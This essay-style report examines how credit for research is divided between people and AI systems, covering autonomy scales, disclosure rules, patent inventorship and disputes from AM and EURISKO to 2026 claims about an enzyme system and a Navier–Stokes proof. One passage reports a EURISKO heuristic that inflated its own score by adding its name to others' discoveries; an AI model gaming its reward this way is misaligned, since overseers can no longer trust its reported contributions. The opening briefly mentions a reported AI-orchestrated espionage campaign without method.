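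Several security experts doubted the account. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and reports Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces others would need to investigate. Dan Tentler, a founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get so much more out of the models than other people could. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Tentler also wanted to see logs. Anthropic corrected the summary a day after publishing it, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

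The critics have not shown that the estimate is wrong, and Anthropic had records that they lacked. But Anthropic inferred the division of labour from the pace, volume and pattern of requests to its own model. A high rate of requests is good evidence that no person was typing them, but much weaker evidence of how much work people did elsewhere, which is needed to calculate AI's share of the total. The account therefore supports the claim that AI carried out most of the visible steps better than it supports any exact percentage of the campaign.

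### What leaves no trace

The most important problem formulation may happen before the first prompt. If the transport officer had spent a month reading complaints before deciding to study the number 12 route, the transcript would still begin with one short question, and CoTrace would give the officer the same score as someone who had picked the route at random. Published prompts, such as those OpenAI released for ten of its mathematical proofs, also leave out any formulation done beforehand.

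Discarded work also distorts the record. If the officer tried the analysis in six sessions and kept only the last, that session might show a clear request and no interruptions because the officer had learned from the first five what to ask for. Even within a session, much of the output may go unused. In *SWE-chat*, only about 60% of the code that agents wrote survived into the versions that users saved. Counting all of the AI's output would overstate its part in the result, although a failed attempt can also be useful if it helps the person work out what the question should have been.

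Knowledge built into a harness is harder to recognise because it can appear in the log as the user's contribution. A program may send the messages labelled as the user's, following a plan that an engineer wrote months earlier or that another model has just produced. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the study's estimates of human involvement are upper limits. Logs can also miss human involvement, since a customer's staff may review an agent's work after it leaves Anthropic's systems. For most business customers, Anthropic also can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session.

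Few outsiders can check these measurements. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of laboratories hold most of the data on real use, while public datasets lean towards casual conversations. The company has begun running studies that outside researchers design, but it collects the data itself and gives the researchers only aggregate results.

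Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Before opening the AI system, people could write down their question, what they have already ruled out and how they will judge success. They could then keep every session, along with the harness's code. Comparing the note with the final requirements would show which requirements the person had from the start, but not which of the others they would have thought of without the AI.

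## Autonomy scales, contribution statements and inventorship rules

Most readers never see the logs behind a result, only a summary such as an autonomy grade, a paragraph about AI use or the names on a patent. Whoever writes the summary has to decide how much weight to give to choosing the question, and the main conventions differ. Some autonomy scales leave it out, others count it as the highest form of autonomy, and it earns almost no credit under patent law.

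Journals generally refuse to list AI systems as authors because the systems cannot take responsibility for a paper, so author lists don't show what AI contributed. Many journals also ask authors to state who did what, often using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy. Its 14 roles include "conceptualization" and "investigation", which roughly correspond to formulating and solving a problem. But *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) points out that credit for conceptualization can be given for either an original idea or a routine problem statement that an AI system would have produced anyway.

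### One result, several grades

Feng and colleagues, who developed Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, grade results by autonomy and significance. The autonomy grade is H if people produced the core mathematics, C if people and AI both contributed something essential, and A if AI produced all the core mathematics without essential human intervention. The significance grade runs from 0 for a student exercise to 4 for a landmark breakthrough.

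Tony Feng and colleagues gave a grade of A2 (essentially autonomous and publishable) to a paper on eigenweights, constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry. Feng and two other mathematicians had calculated some eigenweights in earlier work but did not know how to find all of them. Aletheia found a way, using techniques from a field unfamiliar to them. Feng and colleagues say that people contributed only to the exposition, "aside from posing the original questions", which does not lower the grade on their scale.

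Other scales reserve their top level for systems that choose what to study. The idea goes back at least to 1990. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reports that Zeigler proposed three levels of autonomy that year, with achieving set objectives at the bottom and developing new ones at the top. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on a language model, puts "autonomous objective formation" at the boundary between its levels 4 and 5. On King's scale for AI scientists, level 3 systems work within a predefined question, and level 5 systems identify important problems themselves. The eigenweights result therefore gets a different grade on each scale.

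| Scale | What the grade mainly depends on | Grade for the eigenweights result |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Who produced the core mathematics | A, the highest of three |
| *ZGCM-1* | Whether the AI sets its own objectives | Level 4, one below the top |
| King | Whether the AI finds the question | Level 3, two below the top |
| *AutoResearch AI* | Who controls and verifies the work | Level 2, two below the top |
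| Tian and Narayanan, formulation only | Where the question came from | F-0, the lowest of three |

Only the first grade comes from the scale's creators. The others come from applying each scale's definition. Aletheia did the same work in every row, but calling the result "fully autonomous" would be defensible on the first scale and wrong on the next three.

Even scales that give weight to formulation can define it differently. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which proposes a scale for large research facilities, puts a system at the top if it forms a hypothesis, runs the experiment and updates its model without human intervention. By that definition, the robot scientist Adam arguably reached the top, although its designers had chosen its field.

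*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for chemistry, sets a stricter standard. Its highest level requires a system both to control the scientific agenda and to manage the experiments needed to carry it out. A system that chose excellent questions but left the laboratory work to people would therefore be placed at a lower level, which would not show how well it formulates problems.

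*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the role left to the user. It illustrates all five levels with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The user has framed the question before the grading starts, so the scale cannot show who framed it.

A single grade can also cover very different divisions of labour. Feng and colleagues gave C2 to two papers. In one, on inequalities about networks, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas and several key lemmas, and the two human authors worked out the details. The other extended an Erdős problem that Aletheia had solved. Its authors proved one generalisation and then asked Gemini Deep Think, another Google model, for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". The model proposed one with a rough argument, and the authors generalised it further and proved the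 result. AI therefore helped choose the question in this C paper but not in the A paper on eigenweights, so ranking the two by letter would give the wrong order for AI's contribution to formulation.

Level H has a different problem, because it mixes what people did with what they could have done. In a paper on decision-making algorithms, Aletheia found a better bound than any of the mathematicians who had tried. Feng and colleagues still graded the paper H, partly because they judged that its human authors could have supplied the AI's contribution themselves. That may be true, but nobody tested it. They would also give an H to a paper whose key idea came to a mathematician while talking with an AI that contributed no mathematics of its own, even if the research might not have happened without the AI. Measured by counterfactual contribution, the AI could deserve a great deal of credit for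 such a paper.

### Grading each stage separately

One way to avoid these problems is to give several grades. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes who chooses the scientific objective, who chooses the next experiment, who carries it out and recovers from failures, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses five axes, but its initiative axis covers both choosing the problem and choosing the next action. An agent that decides which file to open could therefore receive the same grade on that axis as one that decides which disease to study.

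Separate grades can show where autonomy is uneven. The *ZGCM-1* team graded the AI's autonomy on each task in its own research. Running experiments and deploying models reached level 4, while designing model architectures and learning algorithms was at level 2. An average would have suggested moderate autonomy throughout. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that a total can hide similar unevenness. If AI leads half of a company's research tasks, it may lead half the tasks in each project, or it may lead all of them in half the projects. In the second case, some lines of research run without human direction.

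The most detailed scheme comes from Tian and Narayanan's article on information theory and has five letters.

| Letter | Stage | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| F | Formulation | 0: a person supplied the target; 1: AI changed the direction of the research; 2: AI originated the question |
| S | Solution | 0: direct prompt; 1: interactive collaboration; 2: harness or agents |
| A | Checking the reasoning | 0: incomplete; 1: by the authors; 2: by an independent expert; 3: by a proof assistant |
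| N | Checking the computation | 0: none needed; 1: ordinary numerical evidence; 2: rigorous certificate; 3: certificate that someone else reproduced or a program formally verified |
| T | Exposition | 0: mostly AI; 1: authors revised an AI draft; 2: mostly human |

The scheme describes how people and AI produced a result but does not divide the credit between them. Tian and Narayanan reject using percentages to divide credit. The S grades describe the kind of interaction, not the amount of AI help, since a single prompt can produce a whole proof.

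Two of their cases show what the extra letters add. In one, an author named Papailiopoulos posed a question about the capacity of a noisy channel and steered a group of AI agents, which developed the arguments, checked one another and wrote the manuscript. He said he did not fully understand the proof. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a proof with guidance from an author named Wu, who then simplified it and wrote the paper. "AI proved the theorem" describes both cases, but the first is graded F-0, S-2, A-0, N-2, T-0 and the second F-0, S-1, A-1, N-0, T-2, so a reader can see that a person has checked the reasoning only in the second.

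### What 24 human questions show

Tian and Narayanan applied the scheme to 24 recent results and graded every one F-0. The S grade is blank for 11 of them because the authors' disclosures do not establish how they used the AI. Another five S grades are inferences from context. For the remaining eight, the public record directly supports a description of how AI took part in the solution. For nine of the 24, the record does not establish who checked the reasoning, if anyone did.

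The unanimous F-0 grades are good evidence that people chose most of these questions, many of which were published conjectures. They are weaker evidence that people did all the formulation in the broader sense, because the F grade concerns the target of the research and leaves out most of the representation and decomposition. For example, two papers by Tan report that AI helped formulate intermediate lemmas, which is part of decomposing a problem, but both are still graded F-0.

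The scheme also requires substantial evidence of how the question arose for an F-2, but Tian and Narayanan assigned F-0 even to the 11 results whose disclosures left the AI's role in the solution unclear. Assigning F-0 is safe for a conjecture that mathematicians posed ten years ago, but less safe for a paper that proves a new bound or finds a better construction, because the AI could have suggested the target without the authors mentioning it.

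The choice of cases may also underrepresent papers in which an AI system posed the question. Tian and Narayanan found most of their cases through an AI-assisted search of preprints, added two manuscripts from OpenAI's collection, and call the selection illustrative. One of the papers is Tian's own. A paper that settles a famous conjecture is easy to notice, and a human almost by definition posed its question. A paper in which an AI system posed a new question may attract less attention, and, as Tian and Narayanan note, its authors may prefer not to say so.

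Even if the 24 results were a random sample, finding no AI-originated question among them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share of up to 12%. If half the authors who had taken a question from an AI system didn't disclose it, the share could be as high as 23%. So the survey makes it unlikely that AI originated most of the questions in this field by late 2026, but it can't show that the practice was rare.

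### Whether an AI system could have asked the question

Lu and colleagues try to avoid relying on what authors say. Under their proposal, peer reviewers would judge a paper's quality as they do now, then ask whether the best automated research system available at the time could have made the same contribution.

- Category A: such a system could have reached the problem formulation from the existing literature.
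- Category B: the work needed human judgement at identifiable stages.
- Category C: the formulation itself was beyond such a system, for instance because it treated as a clue something that the field had dismissed as noise.

These letters indicate who could have formulated the problem, whereas the letters in Aletheia's levels mostly indicate who did the mathematics. The eigenweights paper would probably be in Category A, because an earlier paper had left the question open, but a paper on an equally routine question would be too, even if a person wrote it without any AI.

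One of Lu and colleagues' examples shows the difference between Categories A and B. An automated system compares adolescents in different cultures and reports that the link between social media use and depression is weaker in some of them. A paper that stops there is in Category A. It moves to Category B if a researcher recognises that stigma may make some adolescents less willing to report symptoms, and starts to investigate the measurements instead. The category does not depend on the length of the prompt, so fifty words that point to an anomaly can place a paper in B, even though ten thousand words listing routine steps would leave it in A.

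Journals would publish a selection of fully automated papers as a benchmark to keep reviewers informed. The reviewers' task would still be hard, because they would have to know which questions current systems can find, and there is little good evidence about that. In Si and colleagues' first study, experts rating research ideas agreed only slightly more often than chance. Lu and colleagues tried their framework on two representative cases, too few to show whether different reviewers would give the same grade.

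Category C is also hard to apply. The grade is supposed to reflect what automated systems could do at the time of submission, but Lu and colleagues concede that reviewers can recognise this kind of contribution only in retrospect, since most would initially consider it insufficiently supported. The scheme would therefore be least reliable for the most original formulations.

### What an interaction card leaves out

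Researchers can publish a short account of what each side did instead of grading the result. Feng and colleagues propose a "human-AI interaction card", which lists the main human requests and AI outputs in order and links to the full text. The card for the eigenweights paper has six entries. A person asks for the eigenweights of the type A family of groups, and Aletheia returns a fully correct solution, with its main techniques listed. The person then asks for type C and later type D, and Aletheia solves both by adapting the same tools.

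The card supports the claim that Aletheia supplied the mathematics. It also shows that people split the general problem into families and decided the order, which the grade A2 does not show. This decomposition was modest, because mathematicians routinely divide these groups into the same families.

The card does not show why anyone asked Aletheia this question. Feng and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that the project grew out of an internal benchmark containing a special case whose answer they already knew. At first no model could solve it. When one did, its solution was better than theirs, which encouraged them to try the general problem. The AI made no progress by itself on most of the research problems in that wider effort. Feng and colleagues write that a good intuition for what AI can do may be important for finding the problems where it can make progress. Knowing which question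 to give the AI was therefore part of the human contribution, but the card records it only as a request.

The card also doesn't show how much the harness mattered. Gemini Deep Think used the same underlying model and similar computing power but failed on all three eigenweight requests, so Aletheia's designers may have been indispensable to the result.

Feng and colleagues accept that a card will not suit every project. For long exchanges in which the AI's part was essential, they suggest publishing at least the prompts and outputs that contain the AI's most important new insights. Each project's authors would still decide which insights those were.

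### Why authors may misreport the AI's part

Every account so far except the reviewers' grades depends on what authors choose to say. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 workers at a large technology company about how they assign credit. Each imagined writing a work document with a partner, which was a colleague for a random half of them and an AI system for the rest. They rated how much authorship credit the partner deserved for various contributions, from −3 (none) through 0 (equal authorship) to +3 (sole authorship).

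| Partner's contribution | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share of the writing | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| All of the writing | 2.05 | 2.70 |
| Elaborating on existing ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 |
| Narrowing the scope | −1.69 | −1.38 |
| Adding new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |

The AI received less credit in every row, and all the differences except the last are statistically significant. Narrowing the scope and adding new ideas are closest to problem formulation. The gap for new ideas was 0.24 points, but the uncertainty range is about zero to 0.5, so it could be as large as the gap for equal writing.

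Participants also seem to have counted the request as a contribution when the partner was an AI. An AI that wrote a complete text without being asked scored 2.48, while one that wrote it on request scored 1.85. Being asked made no significant difference to a human colleague's score. Several participants explained that the document would not exist without the person who had started it.

If people think this way about real work, their statements will tend to understate the AI's part. The survey doesn't prove that this happens, because its scenarios were hypothetical and concerned writing, not research. Someone can also remember accurately that an AI wrote half a report while believing it deserves less than half the credit. A disclosure form should therefore ask about events, such as who first proposed the success test, not about how much credit the AI deserves.

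Feng and colleagues describe the opposite incentive. Mathematicians can gain publicity by overstating AI's contribution to their work, and AI companies have obvious reasons to exaggerate their systems' abilities. Feng and colleagues work on a Google project, and Feng wrote the eigenweights paper himself, so their decision to publish the prompts matters more than the grade they gave the paper. The two biases probably affect different papers, since an author who announces an AI breakthrough has reason to overstate the system's role, while one who used AI in an ordinary paper may prefer to understate it. Averaging the two sets of reports would therefore not cancel the errors.

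Many authors do not report their AI use. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, in which about 0.1% explicitly disclosed AI use, although 70% of journals had adopted disclosure policies. They blame incentives, since disclosing can bring stigma and earns no reward.

### Recording decisions as people make them

Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed AI disclosures. Its own disclosure names the model and four uses, including finding examples and recalling words from their definitions. A consultation draft from the International Science Council (2026) proposes principles for a global standard. Authors would report what they used AI for and how it may have influenced the results, with more detail where it replaced a researcher's decision than where it gave minor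 help. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026), the organisers planned three rounds of consultation, with support from publishers and a committee on publication ethics.

The UC OSPO Network's *Who Did the Thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised. The network is developing a protocol called TRACE to record these decisions.

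Trattner (2026) makes a similar proposal in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, published in PLOS Biology. Because AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, Trattner wants researchers to keep a short record, as they work, of the choices that AI shaped. Others could then check this record.

The transport officer in the earlier example about bus delays could keep such a record. One entry might note that the AI proposed counting a bus as late after five minutes, and that the officer considered ten but kept five because the city's reports use it. The conversation log would record only that the officer accepted the suggestion, while the entry would also contain the alternative the officer weighed and a reason that someone else can check.

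It is also harder to alter a dated entry than a memory to fit a story about human insight or machine genius. The entry is still one person's account, and people may leave out choices they didn't notice making.

### Who counts as an inventor

US patent law comes closest to the opposite of the scales that rank choosing objectives highest. It treats the person who conceived the invention as the inventor. The US patent office's current guidance, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), cites a court's definition of conception, which requires "a particular solution to the problem at hand". A broad aim or a research plan is not enough. The idea must be so clear in the inventor's mind that only ordinary skill is needed to put it into practice.

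Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a coating that stops ice from sticking to aircraft wings, and it returns a formula that works. The project is F-0 on Tian and Narayanan's scale because a person supplied the target. Supplying the target does not count as conception in patent law. If the chemist had specified the polymer, the additive and the range of proportions, and left the system only a calculation that any competent chemist could do, the chemist would have conceived the coating. Patent law therefore credits formulation only when it leaves little of the problem to solve.

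The AI system gets no credit under the guidance either. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* that only natural persons can be inventors, and the patent office treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases. Its examiners should reject any application that names an AI system as an inventor.

Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that the office's 2024 guidance applied the *Pannu* factors, which include whether a person's contribution was significant relative to the whole invention. The office now uses these factors only to decide which of several people are inventors. When one person works with an AI system, examiners ask only whether the person conceived the invention and do not compare the two contributions.

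It is therefore unclear who, if anyone, invented the first version of the coating. The system cannot be the inventor, and the chemist did not have the solution in mind when asking for it, but knew the complete invention after reading the formula. The guidance says that inventors may use ideas from others and that AI systems may generate ideas, but it does not say whether learning the whole solution from an AI's output counts as conceiving it.

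Courts have yet to rule on the guidance's approach and are not bound by it, according to a Nixon Peabody analysis summarised in a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). The law firm advises companies to keep prompts that show the AI was carrying out specific human instructions. For example, a request to find genes that meet stated conditions in data from patients with a particular cancer would help show human inventorship, but a request to find every possible therapy in cancer data would not, unless people then did creative work in selecting or testing the results.

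Patents are therefore poor evidence of how much AI systems contribute to inventions. A valid US patent cannot name an AI system as an inventor, and the patent office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. Applicants also have a strong reason to describe the decisive idea as human. According to 商傳媒's summary, a recent court decision suggests that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate a whole patent, including the claims that people did conceive.

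But a company accused of infringing a patent has just as strong a reason to show that an AI system conceived the invention, and it may be able to obtain the prompts through the courts. Readers of a scientific paper seldom have the motive or the power to obtain them.

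## Contested discoveries, from AM and EURISKO to 2026

A famous AI discovery sometimes gets more scrutiny than an ordinary paper. When other researchers re-examine what the system did and what its developers gave it, they often find that people formulated parts of the problem and that the first announcement left this out. An early argument of this kind concerned AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University in the 1970s.

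AM, the program Lenat describes in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, did simple mathematical research. It started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, such as union, and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It kept a ranked agenda of small tasks, such as generalising a concept, with reasons why each looked worth doing. AM repeatedly took a high-ranking task, applied the relevant heuristics, and added any new concepts and tasks to its stock. In one hour it rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also conjectured that a whole number breaks down into primes in only one way (unique factorisation), but it based such statements on examples and could not prove them.

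One of AM's heuristics was to look at the objects for which a function gives an unusually small or large result. When the function lists a number's divisors, this rule picks out the numbers with exactly two, which are the primes. Nobody had given AM the concept of a prime, but the rule encoded something mathematicians had learned from experience, that extreme cases are worth studying. Lenat later called heuristics "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics*.

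Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider complaint that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating their theoretical content. They found AM's techniques obscure and had trouble matching the general description of the program to the detailed account of its rules. This matters for credit because a developer who writes a rule knowing which concept it will produce has done much of the discovering, and a list of the program's results doesn't show whether that happened.

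### What the programming language supplied

Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* with an explanation that gave AM even less credit. AM stored each concept as a short function in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by editing these functions. The edits were crude, but they often produced good mathematics because short Lisp functions and basic mathematical concepts have a similar structure.

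For example, a Lisp function can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items, then doing the same with the rest of each list until one runs out. If AM deletes the comparison, the function tests only whether the lists have the same length, so (a, b, c) now matches (x, y, z) but not (x, y). Grouping lists by length then gives something very close to the whole numbers.

AM made the deletion itself, but it was productive only because of how the function was written. If the function had instead converted each list into one long code number and compared the codes, deleting a piece of it would probably have broken it. The two versions give the same answers for every pair of lists, so someone who looked only at which lists AM treated as equal would have missed the difference.

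Lenat found this out when he tried to have a program discover new heuristics in the same way. A heuristic written in Lisp was much longer than the definition of a mathematical concept, and small changes to it mostly produced nonsense. For AM's successor, EURISKO, he therefore split each heuristic into dozens of short entries, so that small changes were meaningful again. Haase (1987) concluded more generally in *Discovery Systems* that a discovery program needs a close connection between the form of its representations and their meaning.

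So part of AM's success came from John McCarthy, who designed Lisp and also conjectured that the chessboard puzzle would be hard for theorem provers. Lenat at first credited the heuristics. He had not noticed the language's contribution, so even an honest disclosure at the time would have left it out. One way to measure that contribution would have been to rewrite the starting concepts in a less convenient notation and run AM again with the same heuristics.

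### EURISKO and the 60/40 split

EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament based on the science-fiction game *Traveller*. Each player designed a fleet of warships within a fixed budget, under long, intricate rules. Lenat put the rules into EURISKO, which simulated battles and used the results to improve its designs and its heuristics. With its help, Lenat won the 1981 tournament using a large fleet of slow, heavily armed ships that other players thought absurd. He won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules.

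Besides entering the rules, Lenat went through the results after every twelve hours or so of computing, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding ones he liked. He credited about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone.

These two statements are hard to reconcile. If neither Lenat nor EURISKO could have won alone, and nobody would have taken a missing contributor's place, each has a Shapley value of 50%. A 60/40 split would follow if the two together were certain to win, EURISKO alone had no chance, and Lenat alone had a 20% chance. Lenat's share would be ½(0.2) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.6. But Lenat did not say what his percentages measured, and they may have referred to effort or importance. Two further runs would have been more informative, one of EURISKO without the twice-daily weeding and one of Lenat designing fleets with only the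 battle simulator.

EURISKO also had trouble dividing credit among its own heuristics. Each had a score for its worth, which rose when it helped produce something valuable. One newly created heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible score by looking for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of their discoverers.

### BACON and the two columns of numbers

BACON, a series of programs by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues, looked for laws in numerical data. If two quantities rose together, it considered their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it considered their product. If a quantity stayed constant, it reported a law. The table applies these basic rules to three imaginary planets, where D is the distance from the sun and P is the time taken to orbit it.

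| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. That product rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies the two and gets D³/P², which is constant. This is Kepler's third law of planetary motion. BACON also rediscovered Boyle's law for gases and Ohm's law for electric circuits.

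In *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that people had already done the hard part for BACON. Kepler had to work out that distance and period were the quantities to compare, while also taking seriously the idea that the spacing of the planets reflected regular solids. BACON received a table containing only the two relevant variables. Chalmers and colleagues doubted that Kepler would have needed years if someone had handed him that table and asked for an equation.

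Simon's side replied that scientists often start from variables and data that other people supply. In 1900, Max Planck learned of new measurements of heat radiation from a colleague and found a formula that fitted them by that evening, and nobody denies that Planck made a discovery. Simon also pointed out that Kepler had first proposed a law based on the square of the distance, which is close to the D²/P that BACON tries on its way to the right answer. Other programs modelled other parts of science, such as KEKADA, by Deepak Kulkarni and Simon, which proposed experiments and changed direction when a result was surprising.

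Later versions of BACON could also create some variables. For example, the program might receive only the names of two batteries and two wires, and the current for each pair. If battery A gives currents of 2 and 3 through the two wires, and battery B gives 4 and 6, the program can assign the wires the values 2 and 3. It then finds that current divided by the wire's value is always 1 for battery A and 2 for battery B. It has in effect invented conductance and voltage. The program did part of the work of representation, though people still decided to vary batteries and wires and to measure current.

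The two sides even used the same experiment to support opposing views. Yulin Qin and Simon gave students the two columns of planetary data without explaining what the numbers meant, and some found Kepler's law within about an hour. Qin and Simon concluded that BACON's method resembles how people discover laws, while Chalmers and colleagues concluded that BACON's task was far easier than Kepler's. Both conclusions can be right. The experiment concerns how people solve the problem once they have the table, and the speed with which some students did this suggests that most of Kepler's difficulty lay in other parts of the work.

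Langley later accepted much of the factual point but denied that it was a criticism. In *The Computational Support of Scientific Discovery* (2000), he listed five points at which a program's developers or users can affect what it finds.

| Point of intervention | What people do there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | Turn a scientific question into a task that a program can carry out | Asking BACON for an equation |
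| Representation engineering | Choose the variables and notation | Storing AM's concepts as short Lisp functions |
| Data manipulation | Collect, select and clean the data | Giving BACON only distances and periods |
| Algorithm manipulation | Adjust or steer the program | Weeding out EURISKO's heuristics |
| Filtering and interpretation | Pick out results and explain them | Recognising one of AM's new concepts as the primes |

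Langley used "problem formulation" in a narrow sense, since choosing the variables and the data also helps define the task. He recommended that developers openly support human intervention instead of trying to eliminate it. He also described seven computer-aided discoveries that were new to science and the part people played in each. This record is more useful than a claim that a program worked alone, but it covers only the people who built or used the program.

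### The enzyme system in viral DNA

In September 2026, two disputes raised the possibility that AI had also been helped by the unpublished work of people outside the project. The first to involve biology began on 23 September, when Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

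Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. From these they picked 3,500 candidate systems, then narrowed the list to 20 and wrote reports on them. One of the 20, which became known as ART, combines a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats are arranged somewhat like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

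Human scientists then tested ART in the laboratory. When a virus carrying the system infected bacteria, short RNA molecules copied from the repeats appeared, so the repeats seem to have a function, but nobody yet knows what it is. There is no evidence that ART edits genes.

Anthropic says its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work, and that the agents themselves judged which candidates looked interesting. The company published a note in which one agent wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye". The note is good evidence that an agent noticed the pattern, but it does not show why the agent was looking there.

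People had framed the project. Anthropic formed the research group in spring 2026 to look for uncharacterised families of proteins in DNA data, and one team handled everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. The training may have affected what the agents found interesting, even if the prompt contained nothing about it.

The phrase "high-level direction" could also cover very different prompts. Consider three possibilities:

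- "Look for unknown systems in this database."
- "Look for unknown systems around reverse transcriptases."
- "Look for repeated DNA next to reverse transcriptases."

All three are one sentence long. With the last, people would have supplied nearly the whole idea and left the agents a large search. Anthropic's statement that the agents used their own judgement fits the other two better. Whether the scientists or the agents decided to look at reverse transcriptases would still matter a great deal, because that choice excludes most of the database.

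Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes the same pattern. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. He had used Claude extensively and kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private account. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude.

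Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not prove it. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the words "autonomous discovery" suggest. According to The New York Times, Anthropic said in September that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them.

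If Mestre did see the pattern first, the later finding could have come about in three ways. The agents may have found the pattern independently, in which case their success still shows what they can do. Anthropic's scientists may have known enough about the field to point the agents toward it, in which case some of the credit for formulation belongs to those scientists and the researchers they learned from. Or Mestre's drafts may have reached the model through its training, which Anthropic denies. All three would produce similar findings, so the similarity does not establish which one occurred.

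Other scientists disagreed about the value of the agents' contribution. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thought that such systems do "grunt work" very well when specialists direct them, and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought there had been a real change, because an agent had taken a broad direction and then judged for itself what mattered in the data. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) points out that the agents found a pattern around an already known enzyme, and quotes a biologist's widely shared objection that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. That objection is about the value of the step and would apply equally if a person had taken it.

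### The Navier–Stokes proof

Two weeks earlier, a dispute had broken out over one of the most important problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. The official statement has four versions. In versions A and B, the task is to prove that the flow always stays smooth. In C and D, it is to prove that the flow can break down, and an outside force may act on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D on 8 September.

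The force is central to the argument about credit. In the usual notation, where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f the force, the equation can be written as

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − νΔu.

One can design a flow that blows up and let the equation determine the force, instead of choosing a force and solving for the flow. This is a powerful change of representation, but keeping the force smooth is difficult. Individual terms on the right side of the equation grow without limit as the flow speeds up, so they have to cancel almost perfectly.

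Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing this approach and had achieved blowup with rough forces. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, set out to extend it to smooth forces. Buckmaster says they used several language models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and succeeded on 15 August for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. He credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea of the programme.

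OpenAI dates its own effort from 1 September, when staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes. They set groups of agents to work on all the open problems, with different groups taking different versions of Navier–Stokes. They also gave the agents some easier problems, and in roughly 50 hours about 100 agents found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. The winning group, of about 10,000 agents, reached its proof about 88 hours after the effort began.

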